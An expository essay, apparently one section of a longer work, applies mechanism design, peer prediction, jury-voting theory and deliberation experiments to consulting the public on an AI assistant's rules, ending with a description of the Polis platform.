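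Someone has to take the other side of the bets. Kosenok and Severinov point out that if one participant's losses went to another, the recipient might misreport to make the loser look dishonest. With three or more participants, there is usually a way to balance the bets within the group. The stakes also grow very large as signals approach independence. If the users expect to agree 51% of the time instead of 67%, a lie costs 1 on average only if each bet pays 24.5 when reports match and loses 25.5 when they differ. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, recalls that Cremer and McLean doubted whether their result would hold for people who dislike risk or cannot cover large losses. The bets also give participants a reason to collude, because each payment depends so heavily on what others report.

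### When beliefs do not reveal preferences

Neeman's objection applies even to people who don't mind risk and never collude. A bet reveals only what someone believes about others, so to infer her preferences from it, the developer must assume that everyone with the same beliefs also has the same preferences.

In Neeman's example, two people decide whether to pay for a public good that costs between 2/3 and 1 and is worth either 0 or 1 to each of them. If their values were independent, no voluntary scheme could always provide the good when it was worth its cost, because each person would try to make the other pay. With the 2/3 correlation above, bets solve the problem. Neeman then adds a third type of person, who gets nothing from the good but has the same beliefs as someone who values it at 1, so no bet can separate the two types. Once both people have revealed the beliefs typical of those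 who want the good, one person's value reveals nothing more about the other's, and free-riding returns. If the cost grows in proportion to the group, the chance that voluntary contributions pay for the good falls to zero as the group grows, however valuable the good is.

How common such cases are depends on which beliefs one considers possible. In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) consider families of beliefs that contain every mixture of their members. They show that if beliefs fail to pin down preferences in even one member of such a family, full extraction fails in almost all members.

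The result about contributions does not apply directly to a consultation on an assistant's rules, because the consultation does not ask people to fund anything. But a similar problem arises when people with different evidence expect the same reports from everyone else. Suppose a toxicologist has just noticed a dangerous pattern in the assistant's answers. She knows that hardly anyone else has spotted it, so she has exactly the same expectation as a satisfied user, that the other participants will report benefit. The two therefore value every bet on those reports equally, and no bet can induce her to report harm and the satisfied user to report benefit, even though hers is the evidence the developer most needs.

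### One voice among many

A bet has to outweigh what a person could gain by lying, and in a large crowd that gain is very small. McLean and Postlewaite (2002), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, made this precise by defining informational size, which measures how much one person can change the best estimate of the facts when everyone else is honest. In their later version, a person's informational size is the smallest number ε such that, whatever her signal and whatever lie she considers, the lie has at most probability ε of shifting the estimated probabilities by more than ε.

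Suppose that frank medical answers do either more good than harm or more harm than good, with equal probability, and that each participant's experience points to the truth with probability 0.6. The company adopts whichever policy the majority of reports supports. One participant wants the Permissive policy whatever the facts are, and getting it is worth $100 to her. To keep her honest, the company pays a reward to everyone whose report matches that of another participant drawn at random. An honest report matches 52% of the time and a false one 48%, so the reward must be at least 25 times what she could expect to gain by lying:

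| Participants | Chance that her report decides the outcome | Reward needed per match | Most the company could pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20% | $502 | about $5,500 |
| 101 | 1% | $26 | about $2,600 |
| 1,001 | 3 in 100 billion | less than a millionth of a dollar | less than a hundredth of a cent |

The total reward falls even though more people must be rewarded, because each person's influence shrinks much faster than the crowd grows. McLean and Postlewaite prove this in general for people whose signals are independent given the facts. If a person's informational size is small enough relative to how much her expectations about others vary with her signal, small rewards make honesty her best choice on average. She is then also very unlikely to find afterwards that a lie would have gained her more than a small amount. This does not contradict the theorem of Jehiel and colleagues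 that only constant rules are ex post truthful, because ex post truthfulness allows no gain from lying, however small.

McLean and Postlewaite also describe a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, participants report their evidence, receive small rewards, and learn what probabilities the pooled evidence implies. In the second, they report what each policy is worth to them given those probabilities, and the organiser applies the VCG payments. Values are private by then, because nobody has anything more to learn from the others. The first-stage rewards can vanish as the crowd grows, but the advantage people get from knowing their own tastes typically does not. The organiser still needs the VCG payments, because without them a slight change in the published probabilities could switch the decision and give someone a large gain. Small informational size would then no longer guarantee that small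 rewards suffice.

This approach requires many people to hold evidence about the same facts. Lecture slides by the economist William Zame contrast this situation with George Akerlof's market for used cars, where each seller alone knows the quality of her own car. A lie there is certain to change what buyers believe, however many sellers there are. But if buyers want to know whether a particular model of car is reliable, one seller's lie will probably change nothing. A consultation can contain both kinds of question. Thousands of users have some idea whether the assistant's answers about painkillers are clear, but perhaps only one participant knows how it responds to people with a certain rare disease.

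### Rewards without money

Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008), in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, replace the cash reward with a small chance to choose the action. Their opening example is an officer who must decide whether to attack. His subordinates know more about the enemy's strength but have their own reasons to exaggerate it. Each subordinate reports what he has seen and which action he prefers. The officer nearly always follows the majority's assessment. With a small probability ε, he instead picks one subordinate at random and checks whether that subordinate's assessment agrees with the majority's. If it does, the officer takes the action the subordinate prefers. Otherwise, he chooses an action at random.

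In the example with 1,001 participants, an honest report agrees with the majority about 60% of the time and a false one about 40%. A participant is unlikely to be picked, but she is far less likely to cast the deciding report, so an ε of about one in three million is enough to make honesty her best choice. With 101 participants, the company would have to hand the decision to the selected person more than 90% of the time. Small groups become workable when participants have better evidence. For eleven experts who are each right 95% of the time, an ε of 0.15% would be enough.

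The organiser does not need to know anyone's preferences to use this approach, which is an advantage over most mechanisms in the literature. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also settle into equilibria in which they do not report honestly. A further difficulty for a company is that it would have to commit publicly to adopting, on rare occasions, whatever rule one randomly chosen participant asked for.

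### Scoring answers against other answers

The cash reward for matching another participant works only if people expect most others to have seen what they have seen. Suppose harm from the assistant's answers is equally likely to be common, with 50% of users having come across it, or rare, with 10%. By Bayes' rule, a user who has not come across harm expects 24% of the others to have done so, and a user who has expects 43%. Because 43% is less than half, the second user would match a random participant more often by denying what she saw.

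Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, corrects this by turning each report into a forecast of what another participant will report. If a user reports harm, the organiser enters a 43% chance that a randomly chosen participant will report harm too. If she reports none, he enters 24%. He then scores the forecast with a rule that gives people their highest expected score when they forecast the probability they believe, such as 1 minus the squared error. A user who has come across harm expects a score about 0.036 higher if she reports it. The organiser can make this small difference matter more by multiplying the scores by any amount of money.

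The method has two well-known weaknesses. First, the organiser must know the figures of 43% and 24%, which come from beliefs he cannot observe. Second, honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If all participants report no harm regardless of their experience, every forecast is 24% and every outcome is "no harm", so everyone scores 0.94. This is more than honest users can expect, which is 0.75 if they have come across harm and 0.82 if they have not.

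Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the first weakness by asking each participant for her own answer and her estimate of how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric mean of the predicted shares, so an answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. (A second score rewards accurate predictions.) In the example, if harm is common, reporting it earns 0.43 and denying it earns −0.27. If harm is rare, reporting it earns −0.95 and denying it earns 0.20. A user who has come across harm assigns probability 5/6 to harm being common, so she expects 0.20 for an honest report and −0.19 for a false one. A user who has not come across harm expects 0.03 for an honest report and −0.45 for a false one.

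A person can expect to score well by answering honestly, because her own experience makes her think that experience is more common than others will predict. The organiser does not need to know anyone's beliefs, but there must be many participants, and they must start with the same beliefs and update them correctly. The serum gives a dissenter a better chance than simple matching does, because an unusual answer scores well whenever people underestimate how common it is. It still does not work for the toxicologist if she and the satisfied user expect the same answers and predictions from everyone else, because they would then expect the same score from any report.

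Both methods also assume that participants care about their scores and not about the decision. A supplement seller who stands to gain a lot from frank answers will misreport and lose a few points to get them. Scores can therefore work for a shared policy only if something also keeps each person's influence small, as a large number of participants normally does.

### Payments that wait for the outcome

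VCG payments depend on a calculation of what a policy is worth to others. In 2004, Claudio Mezzetti proposed asking them for that value after they have experienced the result. As Zik summarises the design, people first report their signals and the organiser makes the efficient choice. People later report what the result was worth to them, and each receives the sum of the values the others report.

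This works even in Maskin's example of the two tools, where no payment fixed in advance could. User 1 wants tool A and user 2 wants tool B. With signals of (0.2, 0.6), tool A is worth 0.9 to user 1, but tool B is efficient because it is worth 1.2 to user 2. If user 1 reports honestly, the developer builds tool B, user 2 finds that it is worth 1.2 to him, and user 1 receives a payment of 1.2. If she lies to get tool A, she gets 0.9 from the tool but no payment, because user 2 has no use for it. With signals of (0.6, 0.2), tool A is still worth 0.9 to her but tool B is worth only 0.8 to user 2, so she gets 0.9 if she is honest and 0.8 if she lies. Her gain always equals the tool's total value to both users, whatever she believes about user 2's signals.

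The weak point is the second round, where user 2's report of what the tool was worth to him affects only user 1's payment. He therefore has no reason to lie, but also none to be careful or honest. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* modifies the design so that honesty in the second round is strictly better than lying. Under the original design, two friends would also be tempted to trade favours by each exaggerating how much they had enjoyed the result. The payments are also large. If the choice between two policies were worth $10 to each of a thousand people, each person's payment would have to vary by nearly $10,000 with the decision. The company could lower its cost by deducting fixed charges, but that would not reduce the variation.

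It can also help to approach people before they have learned everything relevant. Zik studies a government that may sell a plant to a firm, where only the firm can test the plant's marginal and fixed costs. If the firm already knows both, no mechanism is efficient, because a low marginal cost benefits consumers as well as the firm. The government can do better if it approaches the firm when the firm has tested only the marginal cost. It offers a menu of options to buy the plant later, with a higher fee for a lower final price. A firm that has found a low marginal cost pays the higher fee, and then buys even if its fixed cost turns out fairly high, which is efficient. A developer could use this idea only with people who still have something relevant to learn, such as participants about to test a new feature. It would hardly work with users who have relied on the assistant for years.

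### Settling for a share of the best result

Computer scientists mostly keep the ex post standard and the payments but give up exact efficiency, looking instead for truthful mechanisms that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible value in the worst case. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence*, from March 2026, gives the example of a house for sale. Alice values it at 100 if it is sound and at 1 if it is not, but only Bob knows which. Bob plans to rebuild it, so he values it at 10 either way. In a second-price auction, Bob could say that the house is unsound and buy it for 1. If the seller instead tosses a coin to decide who gets the house, nobody has a reason to lie. The expected value is then 55 out of a possible 100 if the house is sound and 5.5 out of 10 if it is not, which is more than half in both cases.

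Without the coin, a truthful rule may achieve much less. If Bob valued a sound house at 11 instead of 10, no truthful rule could sell it to him only when it was unsound, since he would accept any price at 11 that he would accept at 10. A deterministic rule could then achieve as little as about a tenth of the best value, and more extreme numbers can make that fraction arbitrarily small.

One way to limit the damage is to assume c-single-crossing, under which a rise in one person's signal may raise another person's value by up to *c* times as much as it raises the first person's. At *c* = 1 this is the ordinary single-crossing condition for auctions. With two bidders, or with two possible signals for each bidder, some deterministic truthful rule always achieves at least 1/*c* of the best value. This is useful at *c* = 2, where it guarantees half the best value. But in the last example Alice's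 value rises by 99 when Bob's rises by 1, so *c* is at least 99 and the guarantee is at most 1/99 of the best value.

The other common assumption is submodularity over signals, which requires that a signal add no more to anyone's value when the other signals are high than when they are low. The values in the running example satisfy it because each signal always adds the same amount. The assumption fails when one piece of evidence is worthless without another. Under this assumption, no truthful auction can guarantee more than half of the best value. *Auctions with Interdependence and SOS* (2021) achieves half when each signal has only two possible values. For the general case, *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* gives the best known guarantee, which is within a factor of 3.315 of the best value, or about 30% of it.

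An earlier auction guarantees a quarter of the optimal welfare by dividing the bidders at random and excluding one half from winning. The excluded bidders have nothing to gain from lying, so they can report honestly, and the seller uses their signals to estimate what the object is worth to each remaining bidder. The bidder who values the object most remains eligible with probability one half, and submodularity ensures that the signals from a random half of the others capture on average at least half of that bidder's value.

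*Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) studies a community that must choose one or more projects for everyone, the closest model in this literature to choosing an assistant's rules. Each person has a single signal, and the organiser can charge payments. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even under submodularity, no lottery over truthful mechanisms can guarantee more than picking a project at random, which for ten possible policies means a tenth of the best value. If the organiser can exclude people from a project, as with a library or a swimming pool, a quarter of the best value can again be guaranteed. A developer could apply this result by collecting evidence from a random half of its users and introducing the new policy only for the other half. The first half would have to go without the policy and not mind what the second half received. Cohen and colleagues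 leave open whether lotteries that are truthful only on average could do better.

These are worst cases, but *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* shows that calculating the best truthful rule for a company's own case can be intractable, even for the sale of a single object. With four bidders and no lotteries, it is NP-hard, for any given factor, to distinguish cases where some truthful rule is fully efficient from cases where none comes within that factor of full efficiency. With lotteries, the calculation is manageable relative to the size of the table that lists everyone's value for every combination of signals. But for a thousand people with two possible signals each, that table has about 10³⁰¹ rows. The paper also proves that, without further structure, finding the outcome for even one combination can require a number of look-ups that grows as fast as the table.

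The guarantees also do not carry over from benefits to harms. Suppose Alice and Bob are builders competing to renovate the house, and the job would cost Alice 1 and Bob 10. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected cost of 5.5, and if Bob's cost were 1,000, the expected cost would be about 500 times the minimum. A mechanism that secures half of the possible benefit may be acceptable for an assistant's tone, but half of the benefit is the wrong measure for medical answers, where much of what is at stake is avoiding harm.

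Recent papers have extended the approach to new markets. In *Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values*, Feldman, Mauras and colleagues (2025) study people who arrive one at a time in random order, as users of an assistant do. Their truthful mechanism matches people to items and achieves at least 1/(4e), about 9%, of the best possible value. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) studies worst-case losses in trade between a buyer and a seller. Both papers deal with goods that each go to one person rather than decisions that bind everybody.

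### A thousand participants or millions of ratings

A company that holds a consultation usually has some money for participants, and with a thousand participants it needs very little. The reward in the table is too small to notice, but the company could pay $5 for a match, which would make an honest report worth 20 cents more than a false one. Large bets and Mezzetti's payments are impractical because few people would sign up for a consultation that might cost them thousands of dollars. Hired raters could receive a bonus based on peer scores. Ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button receive nothing, so their honesty depends on how little effect each click can have.

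Later outcomes are easier to observe with continuous feedback. A developer can see whether people return to the assistant after a change and survey them again a month later, whereas a consultation usually ends before its rules take effect. The company could withhold part of the fee until participants had lived with the new rules for a while. In both settings, some of the people affected are never surveyed. For example, someone harmed by a wrong dose may never have used the assistant, and poison centre staff may see them long after the user has rated the answer.

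A company that consults the public on a new question has no record of what participants expect each other to say. The Bayesian truth serum fits this case better than bets or peer prediction, though participants have to give percentages that many of them have never thought about. A developer with millions of ratings can instead estimate how often users who report one thing agree with others, and use this to adjust the scores. The estimates will be wrong if the earlier ratings were dishonest or careless.

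Careless ratings may be more common than dishonest ones, because a person with almost no influence on the result has little reason either to lie or to think carefully. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings express no settled preference. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions, so the inconsistencies do not cancel out in a large sample. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful. Rewards can make people report a signal honestly only if they have one.

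Organised groups threaten every method that relies on a large crowd. In the example with 1,001 participants, suppose that honest answers do more harm than good and that a group agrees to report benefit regardless. Twenty people would have less than one chance in a million of reversing the result, which fits the finding of Gerardi and colleagues that small groups cannot manipulate their mechanism. About 167 people, a sixth of the participants, would have an even chance. If each participant's experience were right only 52% of the time, 39 people would have an even chance. A company that selects participants by lot can keep a group's share of them close to its share of the population, but if anyone can register, a campaign with a mailing list could quickly recruit 39 people.

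A sixth of ten million ratings is far more than most campaigns could produce without automated accounts. But the total matters less than the number of ratings that bear on a given behaviour. If only eleven users in a month rate answers about a particular drug interaction, then to the extent that the reward model treats the topic separately, each of them has as much influence on those answers as a member of the smallest group in the table, and a manufacturer would need only a few employees to outvote the rest.

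## The deliberation approach: sharing information before voting

In the deliberation approach, people tell each other what they know before they vote. The three labelers whose signals were 0.2, 0.3 and −2 would all have chosen a guarded assistant if they had talked first. In the running example, if user 1 only mildly favoured the Permissive policy, she would change her vote after hearing what user 2 had seen at the poison centre. Once everyone has heard everything, nobody's preference depends on hidden facts, so values are private and a majority vote between two policies is strategyproof.

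Deliberation has practical advantages over bets and scores. The developer charges nobody. It also does not need to know β, because each user decides for herself how much the others' evidence matters to her. The toxicologist whom no bet could single out can describe the pattern she has noticed. Online tools such as Polis and the Habermas Machine try to bring some of these benefits to groups too large to meet in one room.

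People may mislead each other in the discussion. McLean and Postlewaite's two-stage procedure also collects evidence before preferences, but it pays people for honest evidence, which an ordinary discussion does not. A discussion followed by a vote is a mechanism without payments, so the impossibility theorem of Feng and colleagues applies to it. Supporters of deliberation must therefore rely on a weaker reason for people to be honest than the ex post standard provides. Economists have looked for such a reason mainly by studying juries.

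### Voting against one's own evidence

Suppose three reviewers vote, without talking first, on whether a developer should block some behaviour of its assistant, and blocking requires all three to agree. The behaviour is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and each reviewer has a signal that is right 70% of the time. All three consider blocking a harmless behaviour exactly as bad as allowing a harmful one.

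Suppose a reviewer's own signal is "harmless" and the other two vote by their signals. Her vote matters only if both of them vote to block, because otherwise the behaviour stays whatever she does. In that case, two of the three signals point to harm, so the chance of harm is 0.7 and she should vote to block despite her own signal.

The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that a majority is more likely than any one person to pick the better of two options. Most proofs of this result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, assumed that people vote for whichever option their own information favours. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that it can be irrational for everyone to vote this way, even when they all have the same goal.

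If all three reviewers always voted to block, though, their votes would reveal nothing, and a reviewer with a "harmless" signal would have no reason to join in. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, such a reviewer votes to block 31% of the time. Two votes to block are then weaker evidence of harm, just weak enough to leave her indifferent. The panel makes these mistakes:

| Procedure | Harmful behaviour allowed | Harmless behaviour blocked | Wrong overall |
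|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unanimity, everyone votes by her signal | 66% | 3% | 34% |
| Unanimity, equilibrium without talk | 50% | 14% | 32% |
| Unanimity after an honest discussion | 22% | 22% | 22% |

A panel of three that votes without discussion does worse than a single reviewer. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer extended the argument to larger juries in 1998 and concluded that requiring unanimity can lead to more wrongful convictions than other rules. With twelve reviewers instead of three, the panel in equilibrium blocks 21% of harmless behaviours and lets 48% of harmful ones through. Counting the twelve signals would give the wrong decision about 8% of the time. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen warned against using the theory to justify abolishing unanimous verdicts, since it describes people's incentives rather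 than how they actually reason and leaves out the jury's discussion.

Strategic voting does not itself cause the problem. McLennan (1998) showed that when people have common preferences, some equilibrium is at least as accurate as sincere voting. If a set of strategies gives the group the best result it can get, nobody who shares the group's goal can gain by changing her own strategy, so those strategies form an equilibrium. In the table, strategic voting lowers the error rate from 34% to 32%. The reviewers could reduce it to 30% by having two of them always vote to block, which leaves the decision to the third. They cannot do better under unanimity without talking, because their votes reveal too little of what they know.

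### Talk among people with the same goal

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added a straw poll, in which jurors cast a non-binding vote and see the totals before the binding vote. If the three reviewers are honest in the straw poll, each learns how many signals point to harm, and all vote with the majority of the signals. No reviewer has a reason to lie, because the others will use the evidence as she would want. Coughlan found that this works under any voting rule when jurors have identical preferences.

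A simple majority vote without discussion would also have been wrong 22% of the time here, so the straw poll only removes the extra errors caused by the unanimity rule. Discussion helps more when some people know more than others. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%. If each votes on their own signal without discussion, the majority is wrong 21% of the time. If they talk and learn who has the better evidence, all three follow the expert and are wrong only 10% of the time.

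Coughlan also showed that unanimity works better if a split jury leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. Suppose a split panel's case goes to three new reviewers. A reviewer with a "harmless" signal can now decide the case in two situations. If both colleagues vote to block (probability 21%), she can make the vote unanimous by joining them, and the same is true if both vote to allow (37%). The second situation is more likely, and her signal is usually right when it occurs, so she does best to vote by her signal. If new panels keep taking over until one is unanimous, the final decision is wrong only 7% of the time, although reaching it takes 2.7 panels on average.

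### Disagreement about how much evidence is enough

People discussing an AI system are unlikely to have identical preferences. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, study jurors who agree that the guilty should be convicted and the innocent acquitted, but disagree about how much proof they need. Suppose two of the three reviewers are lenient and would block a behaviour only if all three signals indicate harm, which makes harm 93% likely. The third is strict and would block it even if only one does, which makes harm 30% likely.

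If everyone knows who is strict, the strict reviewer has a reason to lie. Suppose her signal is "harmless". Her report makes a difference only if both lenient reviewers have "harmful" signals. The chance of harm is then 70%, far above the level at which she wants to block, but the other two will block only if she also reports "harmful", so she does. The same happens under majority rule, since the lenient reviewers are the majority. More generally, in Coughlan's model, no voting rule lets jurors share all their information honestly when their preferences differ and everybody knows how.

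The lenient reviewers can see through this and ignore her, but then they lose her evidence even when it does point to harm. Under majority rule, the two of them can still be honest with each other because they want the same thing and have the votes to get it. Myers (2012) similarly argues in *Interests, Information and Minority Influence in Deliberation* that a citizen's ability to share information depends on whether she shares the majority's or the minority's interest in the outcome. In a consultation where most participants want frank medical answers, a poison centre's employee may have trouble convincing them simply because they can guess which side she is on.

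One might expect matters to get worse when people are unsure of each other's preferences. Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that under majority rule such uncertainty can help. Suppose each reviewer is equally likely to be strict or lenient and knows only her own type. A strict reviewer with a "harmless" signal now has to weigh two situations:

- Both colleagues are lenient and have "harmful" signals. If she lies, they block the behaviour, as she would like. The probability is 5.25%.
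- Both colleagues are strict and have "harmless" signals. If she lies, they block a behaviour that all three signals show to be harmless, which even she does not want. The probability is 9.25%.

If she minds the two mistakes equally, honesty is better, because her colleagues' signals probably resemble her own, which makes the second situation more likely. A lenient reviewer with a "harmful" signal can reason the same way, with the roles reversed.

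The balance is delicate. Write *q* for the chance that a colleague is lenient and *p* for the accuracy of the signals. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's condition for the strict reviewer to be honest is

((1 − *q*)/*q*)² ≥ *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³)

and the lenient reviewer's condition has *q* and 1 − *q* swapped. At 70% accuracy, both hold only if *q* is between 43% and 57%. At 90% accuracy the range widens to between 26% and 74%. Honesty here is Bayesian truthful and no more than that. A strict reviewer who saw the guest list and concluded that the room was mostly lenient would go back to lying.

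Under unanimity, uncertainty does not help. A strict reviewer can lie to win over lenient colleagues without risk, because if the discussion shows that all the other signals are "harmless", she can still veto the block. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, for any number of people and signals with any finite number of values, a fully honest discussion is possible under unanimity only if everybody knows that the members would never disagree after pooling their evidence. In that case, it is also possible under other voting rules.

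Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on which way a given piece of evidence points. They acknowledge that real people often see what they hope to see, but this would presumably make honest discussion harder, so the assumption strengthens their negative result.

Facilitators often ask participants to begin by saying who they are and what they have at stake. According to Austen-Smith and Feddersen, this conflicts with getting all the information out, because full honesty depends on people not knowing each other's biases. They see their argument as support for the view, common among theorists of deliberative democracy, that participants should appeal to the common good and leave out their private interests. However, if a supplement seller need not say what she sells, the others cannot discount her claims to allow for her financial interest.

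### How much the voting rule matters

Austen-Smith and Feddersen's reviewers send one message each and then vote for whatever they prefer. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, allow any conversation, public or private, over any number of rounds. They prove that every threshold rule short of unanimity then has the same set of equilibrium outcomes. Unanimity allows only some of these.

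One of their examples shows how voting rules differ when reviewers don't talk before voting. Each of four reviewers has a signal that is right 75% of the time. Reviewers 1 and 2 want to block the behaviour if at least two of the four signals are "harmful", and reviewers 3 and 4 only if at least three are. If two votes are enough to block, there is an equilibrium in which the first three reviewers vote according to their signals and reviewer 4 always votes to allow. The panel then blocks the behaviour when at least two of the first three signals are "harmful".

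If blocking takes three votes, the panel could get the same result only if reviewer 4 always voted to block. But when her signal is "harmless", her vote decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other signals are "harmful". Harm is 50% likely in that case, which is too low for her to block, so she would vote to allow. Always voting to block is therefore not an equilibrium strategy for her.

A discussion before the vote restores it. The first three reviewers report their signals, the group settles on a decision, and all four vote for it. Reviewer 4 may dislike the decision, but under the three-vote rule she cannot change it alone, so she may as well vote for it. The reviewers' reasons to be honest in the discussion depend on how their reports affect the decision, and the number of votes needed no longer affects that. Under unanimity, however, a single dissenter can still change the result,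 so the group cannot reach some outcomes.

Gerardi and Yariv show that, under fairly weak conditions, the result also holds if nobody uses a strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another. Under these conditions, it does not depend on people voting for things they do not want merely because their votes cannot change the outcome. The main condition is that nobody is a blind partisan who wants one option whatever the evidence. American courts try to remove such people from juries by questioning them in advance, but a company that opens its consultation to anyone with an email address does no such screening.

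The theorem extends to more than two options and covers most familiar ways of counting votes, including plurality and the Borda count. It does not imply that a discussion will go well, because in some of the equilibria nobody believes anyone, and a developer who picks a voting rule still cannot tell which equilibrium the participants will reach. The theorem does suggest that, if no one has a veto, an organiser's time is better spent on the discussion than on choosing between a simple majority and a two-thirds majority.

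### Larger groups and evidence that others can check

Uncertainty about others' preferences tends to disappear as groups grow. A strict reviewer on a panel of three may not know whether her side is in the majority, but in a consultation of a thousand people drawn from a public that is 60% lenient, she can be almost certain that it isn't. In *Deliberation and Voting*, Odora studies voters who agree on the right candidate in some states of the world but divide by ideology in others. If the electorate is large enough, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule.

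The expected gain from a lie in a large group is close to zero, so the result is less serious than it sounds. Odora's theorem implies that a perfectly calculating participant would still lie for that gain, but a participant who mildly dislikes lying would not. Because the gain is so small, McLean and Postlewaite's tiny rewards would also be enough to keep a participant honest. The danger in a large discussion comes mostly from people who can act together.

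The models above also assume cheap talk, meaning that messages are free to send and nobody can check them. Austen-Smith and Feddersen treat this as a benchmark and note that some claims in real debates can be verified. Suppose the reviewers' signals are documents that they can show or withhold but not forge. Suppose also that everybody assumes a reviewer who shows nothing has a "harmless" document. Under unanimity, a strict reviewer with a "harmless" document then gains nothing by hiding it. A lenient reviewer with a "harmful" document need not hide it either, because she can veto any block she dislikes. All the evidence therefore becomes known, even though unanimity was the worst rule for cheap talk. Under majority rule, the lenient reviewer has no veto, so she might withhold the document to stop two strict colleagues from acting on it.

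A developer can make some evidence checkable by publishing logs of the assistant's answers or giving participants time to test the assistant themselves. Participants could then check whether it gets doses wrong. A nurse's impression of how her patients use the answers is harder to verify, so other participants will have to decide whether to believe her.

### What people do in laboratory experiments

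Several experiments have tested whether people behave as these models predict. In Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six had to guess which of two jars was in front of them. Each member privately drew a ball whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to choose the jar that stood for "guilty". Some took a straw poll before voting.

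The three-person groups under unanimity faced the same problem as the three reviewers. In theory, without a straw poll, members whose ball suggested "innocent" would vote "guilty" 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. They voted against their own evidence in this way a little over a third of the time in the small groups and a little under half the time in the larger ones, a smaller increase than predicted. The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well, since unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule.

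Everyone in the straw polls had the same goal, so Coughlan's result predicts complete honesty. Gerardi and Yariv report that participants tended to reveal their information, but less fully than predicted. Some misreporting in these experiments is therefore due to participants' confusion or experimentation, and one should subtract it before attributing lies elsewhere to conflicts of interest.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared groups whose members had the same interests with groups whose members had conflicting interests. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, with or without a free discussion first. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions that theory predicts. Discussion reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule. Participants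 mostly addressed the whole group, and their messages consistently revealed their private information.

Gerardi and Yariv's theorem would predict the smaller differences between voting rules for majority and two-thirds majority, but it does not extend to unanimity. Participants were also more honest than the theory can explain, because they stayed honest where some could have gained by lying. The discussion may have worked so well because people were more honest than purely self-interested players would be.

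Le Quement and Marcin (2017), in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, looked for the reason. Their mixed committees resembled the strict and lenient reviewers, since members needed different amounts of evidence and everyone knew how much each member needed. Coughlan's result rules out full honesty in this case. In one treatment, members sent one message each and then voted. In a second, the experimenters made the signals public, so nobody could lie about them. They also ran both treatments with uniform committees.

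Participants lied little overall. Le Quement and Marcin compared several explanations, including self-interested strategy, concern for others' earnings and naivety shared by all participants. The only one that fitted was that people differ in how far they think ahead. An earlier version of *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* reports that roughly 80% of participants told the truth and then voted with the majority of the announced signals, while the other 20% lied when it benefited them and came close to their own best voting strategy.

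The 20% can do more harm if they all lie in the same direction. Suppose a behaviour is harmful and a large group follows the majority of announced signals. A fifth of its members always announce "harmless", and the rest are honest. If signals are right 70% of the time, 56% of the announcements are "harmful" and the group decides correctly. If signals are right only 60% of the time, 48% are "harmful" and the group decides wrongly. If half of the liars always announced "harmful" instead, that share would rise to 58% and the group would decide correctly again. A consultation that attracts manipulators from only one side, such as the employees of one industry, is therefore at much greater risk than one that attracts them from both.

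The other 80% also pose a problem for a developer who wants to learn people's preferences. They reported their evidence truthfully, but many then voted with the majority of the signals even when, by their own standards, they needed more or less evidence. A vote after discussion can therefore overstate agreement. A developer might do better to ask participants privately, after the discussion, how much harm they would accept for how much benefit, and to record those answers separately from the vote.

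The same habit of counting signals works against the toxicologist. Counting made sense in the laboratory, where all signals were equally reliable. In a consultation, one person may have evidence that outweighs everyone else's, and participants who merely count heads will outvote her even after hearing it. None of these experiments gave participants a reason to tell strong evidence from weak, and none let them gain more than a modest sum by lying. The people with the best evidence about an assistant may also have the most at stake, such as pharmacists or the makers of a drug, and they are likely to have thought harder about what to say than students guessing the colour of a jar.

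## How Polis, collective constitutions and AI mediators combine opinions

Unlike a laboratory jury, which can hear every message before it votes, a thousand people advising a company on its assistant cannot read everything the others have to say. Organisers therefore use software to choose what each participant sees, and a formula or a language model to combine the answers. These choices determine what a participant could gain by misreporting and whether the toxicologist's evidence reaches anyone else.

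### Polis

Polis is an open-source web application for large consultations, started in 2012. The organiser poses a question and writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to each other. Moderators may reject statements before or after other participants see them.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes an early consultation in Taiwan on the legality of Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi and Uber drivers, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. The software found one group in favour of Uber and one against, but both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance.

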